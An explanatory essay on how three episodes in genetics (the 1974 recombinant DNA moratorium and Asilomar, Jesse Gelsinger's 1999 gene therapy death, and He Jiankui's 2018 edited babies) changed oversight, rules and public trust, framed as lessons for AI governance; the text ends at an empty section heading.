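# How single failures have changed the governance of whole scientific fields, and what they predict for AI

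## The three main cases and how they differ

The governance of a scientific field consists of the rules, institutions and shared habits that determine what researchers may do. It usually changes slowly, but several times a single event has changed it within a year or two, along with the field's reputation and direction. The three main cases come from genetics. In July 1974 a committee of American biologists asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments with recombinant DNA. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old volunteer, died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes his team had edited when they were embryos. All three bear on how governments and researchers would respond to a serious accident involving artificial intelligence (AI).

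### The techniques and who oversees them

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. Biologists learned to make it in the early 1970s. Certain enzymes cut DNA so that its ends stick to other ends cut the same way. Biologists can use these enzymes to splice a foreign gene, such as one from a frog, into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry and copy. The bacterium then copies the foreign gene along with its own. The usual host was *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), which grows easily in the laboratory. Much of the early worry arose because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease.

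Gene therapy adds, changes or switches off genes in a patient's body cells. The genetic material is carried into those cells by a vector, usually a virus that researchers have altered to deliver a useful gene without causing its normal disease. The patient's descendants should not inherit any changes from the treatment, whereas germline editing changes the DNA of embryos, eggs or sperm, and the change can pass to every later generation. He Jiankui used CRISPR for germline editing. This tool pairs a DNA-cutting enzyme with a strand of RNA that guides it to the place to cut. Doctors can also use CRISPR on body cells, so whether a treatment is accepted or forbidden depends on which cells they edit.

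Several bodies oversee such work, and they have very different powers. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government agency that is the country's main funder of biomedical research, can withhold money. Its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) advised on recombinant DNA work and later reviewed gene therapy trials in public. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a regulator, decides whether a trial of a new treatment may begin, and it can issue a clinical hold, which stops a trial from starting or continuing. An institutional review board (IRB), a local committee at a hospital or university, must approve research on human subjects. Criminal law can punish people who evaded all of these controls, but only after the fact.

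### The cases in outline

The recombinant DNA case began with one scientist's doubts about a colleague's experiment. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was joining DNA from different viruses, one of them a monkey virus that can cause tumours. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor feared that tumour genes might get into *E. coli* and then into laboratory workers, and Berg held off because he could not rule this out. By the summer of 1973 other researchers had put a plasmid carrying resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline into *E. coli*, and scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg chaired the resulting committee. On 26 July 1974, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and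 colleagues, 1974) asked scientists worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or new toxins, and experiments that would link the DNA of animal viruses to DNA able to copy itself in bacteria. This was a moratorium, an agreed or imposed temporary stop to a type of research. As Time's *DOOMSDAY* noted, the public learned of the danger from the scientists themselves, who published their appeal in both *Science* and *Nature*. An international meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 set terms for resuming the work, and the NIH issued guidelines in 1976.

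Gelsinger had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, an inherited disorder in which ammonia builds up in the blood. He controlled it with a strict diet and almost 50 pills a day. The Pennsylvania trial tested safety and dose, so he did not expect it to make him better; he joined to help newborns with the severe form. According to Live Science's *A tragic gene therapy death that stalled the field for a decade* (2025), the team infused an altered cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene into the artery that feeds his liver on 13 September 1999. He died on 17 September after a severe immune reaction. Kestenbaum (1999) reported the death on National Public Radio twelve days later, in *Gene Therapy*. The next day the Los Angeles Times' *Teenager Dies While Undergoing Experimental Gene Therapy* (1999) reported that 313 gene therapy experiments had been approved and more than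 2,500 people treated without apparent harm, but also without major benefit. Journalists and federal officials then found serious lapses in the trial. According to Distillations' *The Death of Jesse Gelsinger, 20 Years Later* (2019), the researchers had enrolled Gelsinger despite poor liver function, had been slow to report earlier patients' side effects, and had not told him that two monkeys had died from high doses of similar viruses. In January 2000 the FDA suspended human research at the university's gene therapy institute. Within weeks Senator Bill Frist told a hearing that federal oversight of gene therapy "is failing", as quoted in BioCentury's *Gene therapy under the gun* (2000).

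He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, recruited couples in which the man had HIV. His team used CRISPR on their embryos to disable *CCR5*, the gene for a receptor through which HIV enters white blood cells. MIT Technology Review's *Chinese scientists are creating CRISPR babies* (2018) disclosed the project on 25 November 2018, drawing on clinical trial documents that had appeared online, and the Associated Press then reported that twins had been born. The field's leading experts were then travelling to Hong Kong for a summit on human genome editing, whose organisers had apparently not known about the project. A little over a year later, a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of illegal medical practice, sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reported that three edited children had by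 then been born from eight recruited couples, and that prosecutors had evidence that the team had fabricated its ethical review certificate. China also changed its laws. According to *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, a Civil Code adopted in May 2020 requires research on human genes and embryos to respect law, health and ethics, and an amendment to the Criminal Law took effect on 1 March 2021.

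### Feared harm, actual harm and breach of a norm

People were reacting to different things in each of the three cases, and that affects what a response could achieve.

No accident had happened when Berg and his co-signatories called for a halt in 1974. They wrote that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk". Experiments could at least partly settle whether the fear was justified, so they asked the NIH to oversee a programme to test the hazards. They asked for the halt to last only until somebody had evaluated the dangers better or found ways to contain them. When restraint responds to a feared harm and the evidence turns out to be reassuring, scientists can relax the rules without excusing anyone, because nobody has been hurt.

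None of that was available after Gelsinger's death. The harm had already happened, in a trial that the responsible authorities had allowed to go ahead. His family had a legal claim, and investigators had trial records to examine. The inquiry therefore looked back at what had killed him and which conditions the researchers had failed to meet. *Regulatory and Scientific Advancements in Gene Therapy* lists faults including enrolling ineligible patients, a poor consent process, and protocol changes that took effect before the IRB had approved them. Findings like these give people reason to doubt the overseers as well as the researchers, and to ask what was happening in other approved trials.

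He Jiankui breached a recent, explicit norm when he created the gene-edited babies. At the first international summit on human gene editing, the organisers concluded in the National Academies' *On Human Gene Editing* (2015) that clinical use of germline editing would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed on the particular use. He Jiankui went ahead before either condition was met. After hearing him speak in Hong Kong, the second summit's organisers objected in the National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) to the weak medical reason, the badly designed protocol, the failure to protect the research subjects, and the secrecy. They did not list an injury to the twins among their objections, and they said the procedure would remain irresponsible even if an independent check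 confirmed the edits.

In a 2017 talk, He Jiankui urged caution because "a single case of failure could kill the whole field", MIT Technology Review reported. The failure he meant was an unhealthy baby, and he seems not to have expected the condemnation that came without one. Wang and Yang (2019), in *Gene-edited babies*, pointed out that a father with HIV can already have uninfected children through standard fertility treatment, so editing exposed the embryos to risk for no real benefit. This objection would hold even if the children were healthy.

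A field can also disown someone who breaches its norms, which it cannot do after an accident. More than 100 Chinese scientists and scholars signed a statement denouncing He Jiankui's work within a day of its announcement, according to *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies*. Wang and Yang, who also edit genes in China, wrote that He had not been active in their community. Gene therapists could hardly have said the same of James Wilson, a pioneer of their field who directed the Pennsylvania institute.

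These labels describe what set off the response, and the cases overlap in other respects. The Pennsylvania researchers also broke rules, but officials found the worst violations because a patient had died. The edited children may still come to harm. According to He Jiankui's own data, one twin kept a normal copy of *CCR5* and the other had two altered copies, and nobody had studied how those alterations affect people.

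### What to compare

Political scientists have two terms for the moments when such changes happen. A focusing event is a sudden, visible and harmful event that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. A policy window is a short period when rules can change because a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Both ideas go back to a 1984 book by John Kingdon. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, sets out his framework in detail.

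Gelsinger's death fits the definition of a focusing event well, and so does the news from Shenzhen if a breach of a norm can count as harm. The 1974 moratorium fits it badly. The political scientist Thomas Birkland allows for events that only reveal possible future harm, but here the sudden event was the publication of a letter written by the people whose work it restricted.

Four effects can be followed through each case: the rules, public trust, the direction of research, and how long the changes last. In outline:

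| Case | Rules | Public trust | Research direction | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 (feared harm) | NIH guidelines in 1976; none of the proposed laws passed | Scientists' caution did much to calm public concern, in the National Library of Medicine's view | A brief delay, then steady work under common rules | The NIH could amend the guidelines, and within a few years experience suggested little danger |
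| Gelsinger, 1999 (actual harm) | Closer monitoring, more inspections and a new system for reporting side effects | Press coverage showed researchers as reckless; "gene therapy" became a label to avoid | Funding dried up for years; Wilson and others turned to safer vectors | By 2009 one bioethicist thought oversight "has flattened", as Distillations reports |
| Gene-edited babies, 2018 (norm breach) | Prison terms, then new articles in China's civil and criminal codes | Scientists condemned the work at once; the wider public's reaction is harder to read, since over 60% in a Chinese poll just beforehand had favoured legal editing against disease | Summit organisers still ruled out germline trials but welcomed the editing of body cells | Statutes, which are harder to loosen than guidelines |

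These cases are famous largely because they changed something, which makes it risky to generalise from them. Failures that changed nothing are harder to find. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) observe that many disasters never produce the kind of mobilisation that moves an issue up the political agenda, and they cite research suggesting that one-off events tend not to open policy windows. The windows open more often as experience of a problem builds up. Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter.

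In July 2007 a patient died in a trial of a new gene therapy for arthritis, and the death at first looked like a reaction to the treatment. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Gene therapy patient dies* (2007) reported that the news immediately revived memories of Gelsinger. The 2019 Distillations history of the field discussed Gelsinger's death at length but did not mention the arthritis patient.

Other failures stay hidden from the public. A six-year-old girl died in March 2025, days after receiving an experimental gene-editing treatment at a Shanghai hospital, according to The Straits Times' *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire* (2026). The public learned of her death in July 2026, and only because journalists had investigated, as Times Higher Education's *Child's death spotlights clinical trial concerns in China* (2026) noted. In November the authorities fired two researchers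 and disciplined others. Investigators had found that the team never flagged warning signs in the primate safety study and that a published paper left out the death, The Straits Times' *China fires researchers after child dies in gene-editing trial* (2026) reported. The case closely resembles Gelsinger's, except that hardly anyone knew about the death for sixteen months, so it could not focus attention during that time.

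A second reason for caution is that the three cases are not independent. The RAC grew out of the 1974 appeal, and after Gelsinger died it spent three days reviewing the science and the incident, as Seachrist reported for BioWorld. The 2015 norm against germline editing came about in much the same way as the 1974 moratorium. *Trust in Science* traces both from informal talks among peers to a published call for a ban and then a larger conference. Some of the same people took part in both. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, chaired the 2015 summit committee, and Paul Berg sat on it.

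## A voluntary halt before any accident: recombinant DNA

### From a telephone call to a public appeal

Robert Pollack telephoned Paul Berg in June 1971 to question his plan to put DNA from the monkey virus SV40 into *E. coli*. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but dropped the experiment a few months later after talking with colleagues, according to *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025). The National Library of Medicine says Berg never meant to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Either way, no rule required him to stop, and his decision affected only his own laboratory.

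At first, the argument was about more than safety. Berg presented his plans that summer at a school for molecular biologists in Erice, Sicily, where about eighty people argued until midnight over whether anyone should do such work. According to John Lear's 1978 account, which Cobb quotes but faults on some details, moral objections dominated the discussion, and Berg, who would have preferred to discuss health hazards, had no chance to speak.

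In January 1973, Berg organised a first, smaller meeting on laboratory hazards at Asilomar. Many of the people then starting to work with viruses were biochemists, who thought of viruses as chemical reagents and were not used to microbiologists' precautions. Some participants thought the precautions would cost too much. Francis Black of Yale complained that they would reduce the number of grants and delay the control of cancer, and said researchers ought "to accept some risk", as *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts.

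In June 1973, a majority at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids voted to send an appeal to the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's co-chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), wrote that certain hybrid molecules could be hazardous to laboratory workers and the public. They suggested that a committee study the problem but did not ask anyone to stop the research.

In July 1974, Berg's committee asked colleagues to defer certain experiments, including the one Pollack had telephoned about. Two of the eleven signatories, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had done the plasmid work that prompted the Gordon Conference letter, so they stood to lose by the restraint they were calling for. The committee also kept the halt narrow. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* asked only that researchers weigh their plans carefully before joining ordinary animal DNA to bacterial plasmids,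 though the committee knew that such DNA often contains sequences also found in tumour viruses. The committee called for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the halt a rough date for review. Many scientists protested, and the committee could not enforce its request, but according to the National Library of Medicine, everyone observed it.

### What the Asilomar meeting decided

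The NIH established the RAC on 7 October 1974, as Berg's committee had asked. The international meeting followed at Asilomar in the last week of February 1975. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976) lists 150 attendees, including 52 foreign scientists, 16 press representatives and four attorneys.

The scientists at Asilomar had to decide whether to end the pause and, if so, on what terms. Most agreed that the bulk of the work should go ahead behind suitable barriers. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers' report to the Academy, acknowledged that nobody could estimate the risks accurately. But researchers could rank experiments by a rough judgment of hazard, build containment into the design of each one, and strengthen it as the estimated hazard rose. The report proposed four levels, from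 minimal to high risk. Standards would start strict, and scientists would tighten or relax them as they learned more.

An important accomplishment of the meeting, according to its organisers, was the idea that geneticists could construct bacteria and vectors too weak to multiply outside the laboratory. This might make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Until these were available, containment had to rely mainly on physical barriers, which depend on people following procedures.

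Some experiments remained off limits: cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than 10 litres of any culture that could make a harmful product. For most other work, the halt had lasted seven months.

### How the 1976 Guidelines worked

The RAC held its first meeting immediately after Asilomar and advised the NIH to use the conference's recommendations until it could write more detailed guidelines, which took sixteen months. Many people wrote to criticize the committee's draft of July 1975, mostly for being too lax. A subcommittee rewrote it, and in December the RAC compared three versions line by line and voted on each item. Donald Fredrickson, the director of the NIH, then took the result to a public meeting of his own advisory committee, which he had enlarged with consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment. He issued the Guidelines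 on 23 June 1976. According to their introduction, the hazards "may be guessed at, speculated about, or voted upon", but nobody could know them without experiments.

The Guidelines had two scales, one for the laboratory and one for the organism.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | An ordinary laboratory with standard microbiological practice; work on open benches |
| P2 | Limited access during experiments; no pipetting by mouth; safety cabinets for work that produces a lot of fine spray |
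| P3 | Controlled entry; air pressure lower than in the rest of the building; all work with open vessels in safety cabinets |
| P4 | An isolated facility with airlocks, a change of clothing and a shower on leaving; sealed cabinets; treatment of waste and exhaust air |
| EK1 | The standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12, with vectors that do not readily spread |
| EK2 | A genetically weakened host or vector, so that no more than about one in 100 million survives outside special laboratory conditions |
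| EK3 | An EK2 system whose weakness researchers have confirmed by tests in animals |

Every permitted experiment with *E. coli* needed a level from each scale, so that one kind of barrier would still hold if the other failed, as Singer (1977) explained in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines*. K-12 does not usually settle in a healthy gut, but it survives the passage through and might pass a plasmid to hardier bacteria there. The plasmids allowed at EK1 cannot transfer themselves. They can move only if their host first picks up another plasmid that enables the transfer, which happened very rarely in laboratory tests.

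NIH also expected that most foreign genes would be a burden to the bacteria carrying them. It calculated that if altered bacteria made up 90% of a population but grew 10% more slowly than their natural rivals, they would fall to one in a million after 207 generations, or a little over eight days at one generation an hour. This calculation does not apply to a gene that helps its host, such as one for antibiotic resistance. Experiments with new resistance genes were first on the list that Berg's committee had asked scientists to defer.

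Cloning SV40 DNA in *E. coli*, the experiment that had worried Pollack, shows how the scheme worked. A researcher planning it in early 1977 would first have checked the list of prohibited experiments. These included cloning DNA from dangerous pathogens, cloning genes for potent toxins, any deliberate release into the environment, and cloning DNA from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as a moderate risk. The institute rated SV40 as a low risk, so the experiment could go ahead.

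The researcher would then have looked up the source of the foreign DNA. For an animal virus, the Guidelines required either P4 with EK2 or P3 with EK3. Nobody had yet submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the researcher would have needed a P4 facility, which only a few sites had, and a certified EK2 system, such as the weakened strain χ1776. After cloning a piece of the virus and showing through tests that it contained no harmful region, the researcher could ask the NIH for permission to move down to P3 with EK2.

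The Asilomar organisers would have let the same researcher start at roughly that lower level. They had recommended moderate-risk containment, equivalent to P3, with a host and vector whose growth was restricted. NIH (1976) acknowledged when it announced the Guidelines that the Asilomar recommendations would have allowed research under less strict conditions.

Requirements also fell as researchers learned more about the DNA they were handling. A "shotgun" experiment, which clones a random mixture of an organism's DNA fragments, required P3 and EK2 for bird DNA. Researchers could clone a single bird fragment, purified to 99% and free of harmful genes, one step lower on either scale, at P2 with EK2 or P3 with EK1.

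### Whom the rules bound

The NIH enforced the Guidelines through research grants, not law. An applicant had to estimate the hazards and describe the containment. A biohazards committee at the applicant's institution certified the facilities, procedures and training. The NIH's grant reviewers then assessed the hazards themselves while judging the science, and NIH staff could not make an award without a signed memorandum of agreement. Since the NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, few academic biologists could ignore its rules. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Department of Defense and two other federal agencies had said they would apply the same rules to their own grantees.

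The original Guidelines bound only research that the NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982), so they did not stop a company spending its own money from growing altered bacteria in large tanks, releasing them outdoors, or carrying out any other experiment on the prohibited list. Singer expected private laboratories to mostly comply voluntarily, but she did not want to rely on it. In a letter about the Guidelines, she argued for a federal law covering all work in the United States regardless of who paid for it, partly to prevent conflicting state and local rules.

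In March 1977, a committee of federal agencies also recommended legislation. Congress considered several bills that year but passed none. The federal rules therefore remained voluntary for industry, and local governments were already moving toward the conflicting rules that Singer had hoped to avoid.

### The Cambridge hearings

Early in 1976 Harvard was preparing to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025), it advertised the required public meeting in a local newspaper's classified pages, and the notice mentioned "animal cells, tumors, viruses, and plasmids" but not recombinant DNA. Few people came, but some Harvard biologists objected to the laboratory. Ruth Hubbard asked whether visitors to the building might become infected, and Carroll Williams said he would move his offices if the laboratory went ahead. The left-wing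 group Science for the People, which had told the Asilomar participants in an open letter that the public must take part in such decisions, warned that the laboratory's exhaust would blow towards a daycare centre.

In June a newspaper cover story headed "Biohazards at Harvard" reached the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had often picked fights with the university and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. He called hearings and asked why the work should be done at P3 in one of the most densely populated cities in the country when it could go to a P4 laboratory somewhere remote. The Asilomar participants had not had to answer that question. Vellucci also asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health how he would feel if the laboratory were in Brookline, where the dean lived. The dean said he would sympathise with the mayor's position.

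Cambridge could act because Massachusetts towns had broad powers to prevent threats to public health. That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work, which was compulsory and much wider than the voluntary halt Berg's committee had asked for. It also appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians, a former mayor and neighbourhood leaders, who ran their inquiry as a kind of citizens' court. In January 1977 the board reported that the philosophical questions about genetic engineering lay beyond its task, but that scientists should not settle the risks and benefits among themselves. It recommended more precautions than the NIH required, and the city then wrote its own regulations.

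These regulations applied to private companies as well as universities. In June 1982 a technician at the biotechnology firm Biogen poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink while the firm was negotiating with the city over a larger plant. Biogen's president faced pointed questions from officials and ended up sampling water from nearby sewers. Scheffler counts ninety communities in the Boston area that had their own rules by 2024, so the National Library of Medicine cannot be right about local controls when it writes that none of the federal, state and local controls proposed in the 1970s became law. Scheffler also argues that the rules helped the local industry by giving companies and investors settled conditions instead of an unpredictable public dispute.

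### Responsible restraint or a narrowed agenda?

Admirers of Asilomar can point out that scientists gave up experiments they wanted to do, before anyone had been hurt and without anyone forcing them. The rules became stricter between the conference and the final Guidelines, partly because critics wrote in. The Guidelines also provided for annual review, which later allowed the NIH to relax them. The National Library of Medicine judged that the Guidelines avoided potential problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. However, the good outcome is weak evidence for the containment scheme itself, because a laxer scheme would probably have ended just as well if the hazards were as small as later experience suggested.

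Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees Asilomar's legacy in its approach to scientific self-regulation rather than in any specific rule, and calls the meeting's reputation "near-mythic". The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the organisers excluded ethical issues, including human genetic intervention, and possible abuses of the research, so that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends". GMWatch (2025), a group that campaigns against genetic engineering, quotes him with approval. Susan Wright, another historian of the period, describes the conference as a political event in an email that appears in *spineless again*, a newsletter from Biosafety Now, a campaign group to which she belongs. In her view, the NIH had already decided on voluntary controls, and the organisers had to keep military, industrial and medical uses off the agenda to support that decision.

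The conference's own statement supports much of this. Berg and colleagues mentioned industry, medicine and agriculture only as places where large-scale use might one day cause serious safety problems. They did not mention weapons, although Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) note in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* that the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans biological weapons, came into effect a month after the meeting. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not at Asilomar, and Cobb thinks he would have improved the discussion of that threat. The omission matters because containment protects only against accidents. Weakened strains and sealed cabinets do not stop someone who intends to cause harm and can choose a different strain.

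Ethics dropped out of the discussion more gradually. It had dominated the evening at Erice, and it came up again at the 1973 meeting, to which Berg invited Richard Roblin, the co-author of an early article on gene therapy. According to *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*, the American debate shifted between about 1975 and 1977 from altering human beings to the escape of dangerous microbes and who should regulate the research. Shortly before the conference, a Wisconsin man named Kenneth Quade wrote to Berg to press the older questions, reminding him that scientists themselves had urged the public to start discussing the moral and political side of genetic engineering.

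The narrower agenda can be defended on practical grounds. A committee could turn containment into a table of requirements within sixteen months, but it could not have settled whether anyone should alter human heredity in the same way, and laboratories were waiting to resume work that had nothing to do with that question. The drawback was that biologists' most successful attempt at self-regulation up to then left them no rules for germline editing.

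The public's small role is harder to defend. Reporters attended Asilomar only to cover it. When the NIH issued the Guidelines, the RAC had one member from outside the sciences, a professor of government, although the agency had also nominated an ethicist. Fredrickson released the rules before completing the environmental review that federal law called for, because he thought months without any rules would make an escape more likely. The public could comment on the environmental impact only after the release.

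The organisers of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting in February 2025 responded to some of these criticisms. They brought together more than 300 people, including social scientists, artists, regulators and a group of 60 younger participants, and put biological weapons on the programme, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, told Michigan Public (2025) that in 1975 only "a very tiny number of people" did this kind of work, so it was possible to keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, which makes him doubt that a meeting like Asilomar could happen again. He also now believes that researchers should not decide alone.

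## From one death to a field-wide inquiry: Jesse Gelsinger

### The trial and the death

In December 1995 the RAC, the committee that Berg and his colleagues had called for in 1974, approved the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger would die. The vote was 12 to 1, with four abstentions. Steinbrook's *The Gelsinger Case* describes a long discussion before the vote, in which members questioned whom the researchers planned to treat and how they would deliver the virus.

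Ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) is a liver enzyme that the body needs to turn ammonia, a waste product of protein, into urea. Between one in 40,000 and one in 80,000 people are deficient in it. Babies with no working enzyme usually die in infancy. Some of Gelsinger's cells carried a faulty gene and others a normal one, so he had only a partial deficiency, but in December 1998 ammonia still put him in a coma and he needed a ventilator. A liver transplant corrects the disorder, so OTC deficiency was a natural test case for delivering a gene to the liver.

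James Wilson's group first planned to treat newborns who were dying of the disease. They switched to adults with mild forms, partly because it is hard for the parents of a dying baby to consent freely, and partly because side effects would be hard to recognise in a child already dying. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist in Wilson's own department, favoured the switch. Some RAC members did not, and one reviewer preferred giving the virus to severely affected children, through a vein. Steinbrook thinks either choice of patients was defensible.

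The researchers gave way on the delivery method and agreed to put the virus into the general bloodstream. In 1997 the FDA asked them to go back to infusing it directly into the liver, but nobody told the RAC about the change. The reasoning was that the virus would end up in the liver anyway, and that infusing it there might keep it out of other organs.

The cold virus that carried the gene was an adenovirus with two of its genes deleted so that it could not multiply. The trial followed the dose-escalation design usual for a first safety study, in which researchers give a few people a low dose, look for harm, and then give the next few people more. Penn planned six groups of three or four, with doses rising from 2 billion virus particles per kilogram of body weight to 600 billion. The highest dose was three times the one before it. Gelsinger was the eighteenth participant, the youngest, and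 the second to receive the highest dose. The first person at that dose had only the same kinds of passing symptoms as the others, such as fever, muscle aches and abnormal blood tests. On 13 September 1999 Gelsinger received 38 trillion particles in an ounce of fluid over two hours.

About 18 hours later he became confused and jaundiced, which had not happened to any of the other 17. Inflammation spread through his body, his blood began to clot inside the vessels, and his organs failed. He died on 17 September, 98 hours after the infusion. Pathologists found large amounts of the virus in his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow as well as his liver. The NIH's reviewers inferred that the virus had filled the places in the liver where it could attach and that the excess had entered his bloodstream. The FDA had hoped to avoid this by choosing the artery. Although the virus could no longer multiply,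 its protein shell probably helped to provoke the immune reaction.

In 2003 the research team published its own account of the death and pointed to a "steep toxicity curve", meaning that a modest increase in dose can bring a large increase in harm. Dose escalation gives little warning of such a curve, because one group of patients may look well even when the next dose is too high.

### What investigators found at Penn

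The team reported the death to the NIH at once and attributed it to the treatment. A Tucson newspaper carried the story within days, but few people elsewhere knew of it until the *Washington Post* published an article on 29 September. Federal officials then went through the trial's records.

Gelsinger had passed his screening tests in June, but on the day of the infusion his liver function was below the protocol's minimum. The team went ahead anyway. Earlier participants had suffered grade III liver toxicity, which under the protocol required the researchers to put the study on hold. They did not stop the study or promptly tell the FDA. A hold would have prevented Gelsinger's infusion unless the trial later resumed. The researchers had also promised to tighten the eligibility rules to exclude people at risk of liver damage, but they never did.

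The animal results are less clear-cut than short accounts of the case suggest. Rhesus monkeys that received 10 trillion particles per kilogram developed clotting disorders and liver failure much like Gelsinger's, and some died, but their dose was roughly 15 times his. Monkeys given his dose, 600 billion particles per kilogram, had only minor liver toxicity. The results showed what kind of harm to look out for, but not that Gelsinger's dose would kill a person. The researchers were slow to send the results to the FDA and left the monkeys' deaths out of the consent form.

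They did warn him in that form that the virus might inflame his liver, that this could threaten his life, and that he might need a transplant. Gelsinger understood that he could die and told his father so. But nobody told him that earlier participants had suffered serious side effects.

Wilson's and the university's financial interests made all of this look worse. Wilson had helped found Genovo, which held the rights to market his gene therapy discoveries. He and his family owned 30% of the company and the university owned 3.2%, and by 1999 Genovo was paying more than $4 million a year to the institute he directed. Penn's conflict of interest committee had examined the arrangement in 1995. The draft minutes of one meeting include a question, removed from the final version, about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability if a patient died. The committee allowed the arrangement but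 made Wilson's shares non-voting and kept him off the company's scientific advisory board. The consent form disclosed in one sentence, without amounts, that Wilson, Penn and Genovo had a financial interest in success, though even that much disclosure was highly unusual at the time.

Steinbrook found no evidence that these interests had anything to do with Gelsinger's death, but neither Wilson nor Penn could prove that they hadn't. In August 2000, less than a year after the death, another company agreed to buy Genovo for shares. Wilson's shares were then worth about $13.5 million, though their value later plummeted.

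### What the 691 events were

The inquiry spread beyond Penn because researchers elsewhere were using the same kind of vector. Adenoviruses carried the genes in about a quarter of the 372 gene therapy trials registered with the NIH. On 2 February 2000, the official in charge of the NIH's oversight told a Senate subcommittee that the agency had alerted every principal investigator in the field and asked all those using adenoviruses for their safety data (Patterson (2000), in *Statement of Amy Patterson, M.D.*). The NIH knew whom to ask because the rules that grew out of the 1974 appeal required researchers to register their trials.

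The NIH wanted to know whether the vector was dangerous, but the replies showed how much researchers had been leaving out of their reports. *Reports Disclose 691 Deaths and Illnesses*, California Healthline's summary of a *Washington Post* article, gives the figures that later accounts repeat. The NIH now had 691 serious adverse events on file, 652 of which it had never seen before. Researchers had reported the other 39, less than 6% of the total, as they should have.

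The NIH's figure of 691 is a count of events, so a patient who went into hospital twice could appear twice. Distillations instead describes the 691 as volunteers who had died or fallen ill. The count was provisional and covered only trials using adenoviruses. By early March the NIH had raised it to 970, according to California Healthline's *HUMAN TRIALS*, and had disclosed about 100 further events in experiments of other kinds. Distillations gives the period as the seven years before Gelsinger's death, but Patterson did not date the events in her testimony.

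Above all, a serious adverse event counted toward the 691 whether or not gene therapy had caused it, and many participants were already gravely ill. Patterson told the senators that most of the events came from the patient's underlying disease, from other drugs such as chemotherapy, or from known effects of the vectors, such as fever. Vera Hassner Sharav, of the campaign group Citizens for Responsible Care and Research, objected that nobody could rule out the treatment as the cause of a death without knowing the cause, and many of the late reports gave none. She had a point, but it leaves unknown how many people gene therapy harmed. The count does show that researchers had largely ignored a reporting rule.

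It does not establish that they had hidden everything from the government. The FDA had its own reporting requirement, with different timing and scope, so some of the 652 events may have reached the FDA but not the NIH. The difference mattered because the NIH discussed such reports in public and passed them on to other researchers. The NIH's rule was also weaker than the press summary's reference to federal law implied, because it was part of the Guidelines, which the NIH enforced through its funding.

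Researchers gave several reasons for not reporting adverse events. Some thought the duty to report had lapsed in 1996, when the NIH began to give up its power to approve trials, although every approval letter had mentioned the duty. According to California Healthline, LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist at Georgetown University, told the Senate hearing that researchers no longer took the RAC seriously without that power. Patterson replied in effect that the duty had never depended on it. Others admitted that news of deaths could reduce investors' confidence in a company. Clearer letters might correct the misunderstanding, but they would not remove this financial motive. Some sponsors had begun marking their reports confidential, which kept the RAC from reviewing them. In November 1999 the NIH proposed requiring reports within 15 days and treating them as public unless it granted an exception, according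 to Clinician.com's *NIH: Report all adverse events in gene studies*.

Some of the disclosures were serious. At one medical centre, doctors had suspended a trial in June 1999 after three of the first six participants died, all of them people with terminal cancer. At another, researchers had not promptly told the NIH of two deaths in trials of a gene meant to grow new blood vessels. Henry Waxman, a Democratic congressman from California, asked the NIH for copies of all 652 reports on 31 January 2000 and received them nine days later, according to his published correspondence with the agency. By the end of February, the NIH had announced that it would examine the records of more than 400 trials from the previous decade, involving over 4,000 patients.

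### Did all the trials stop?

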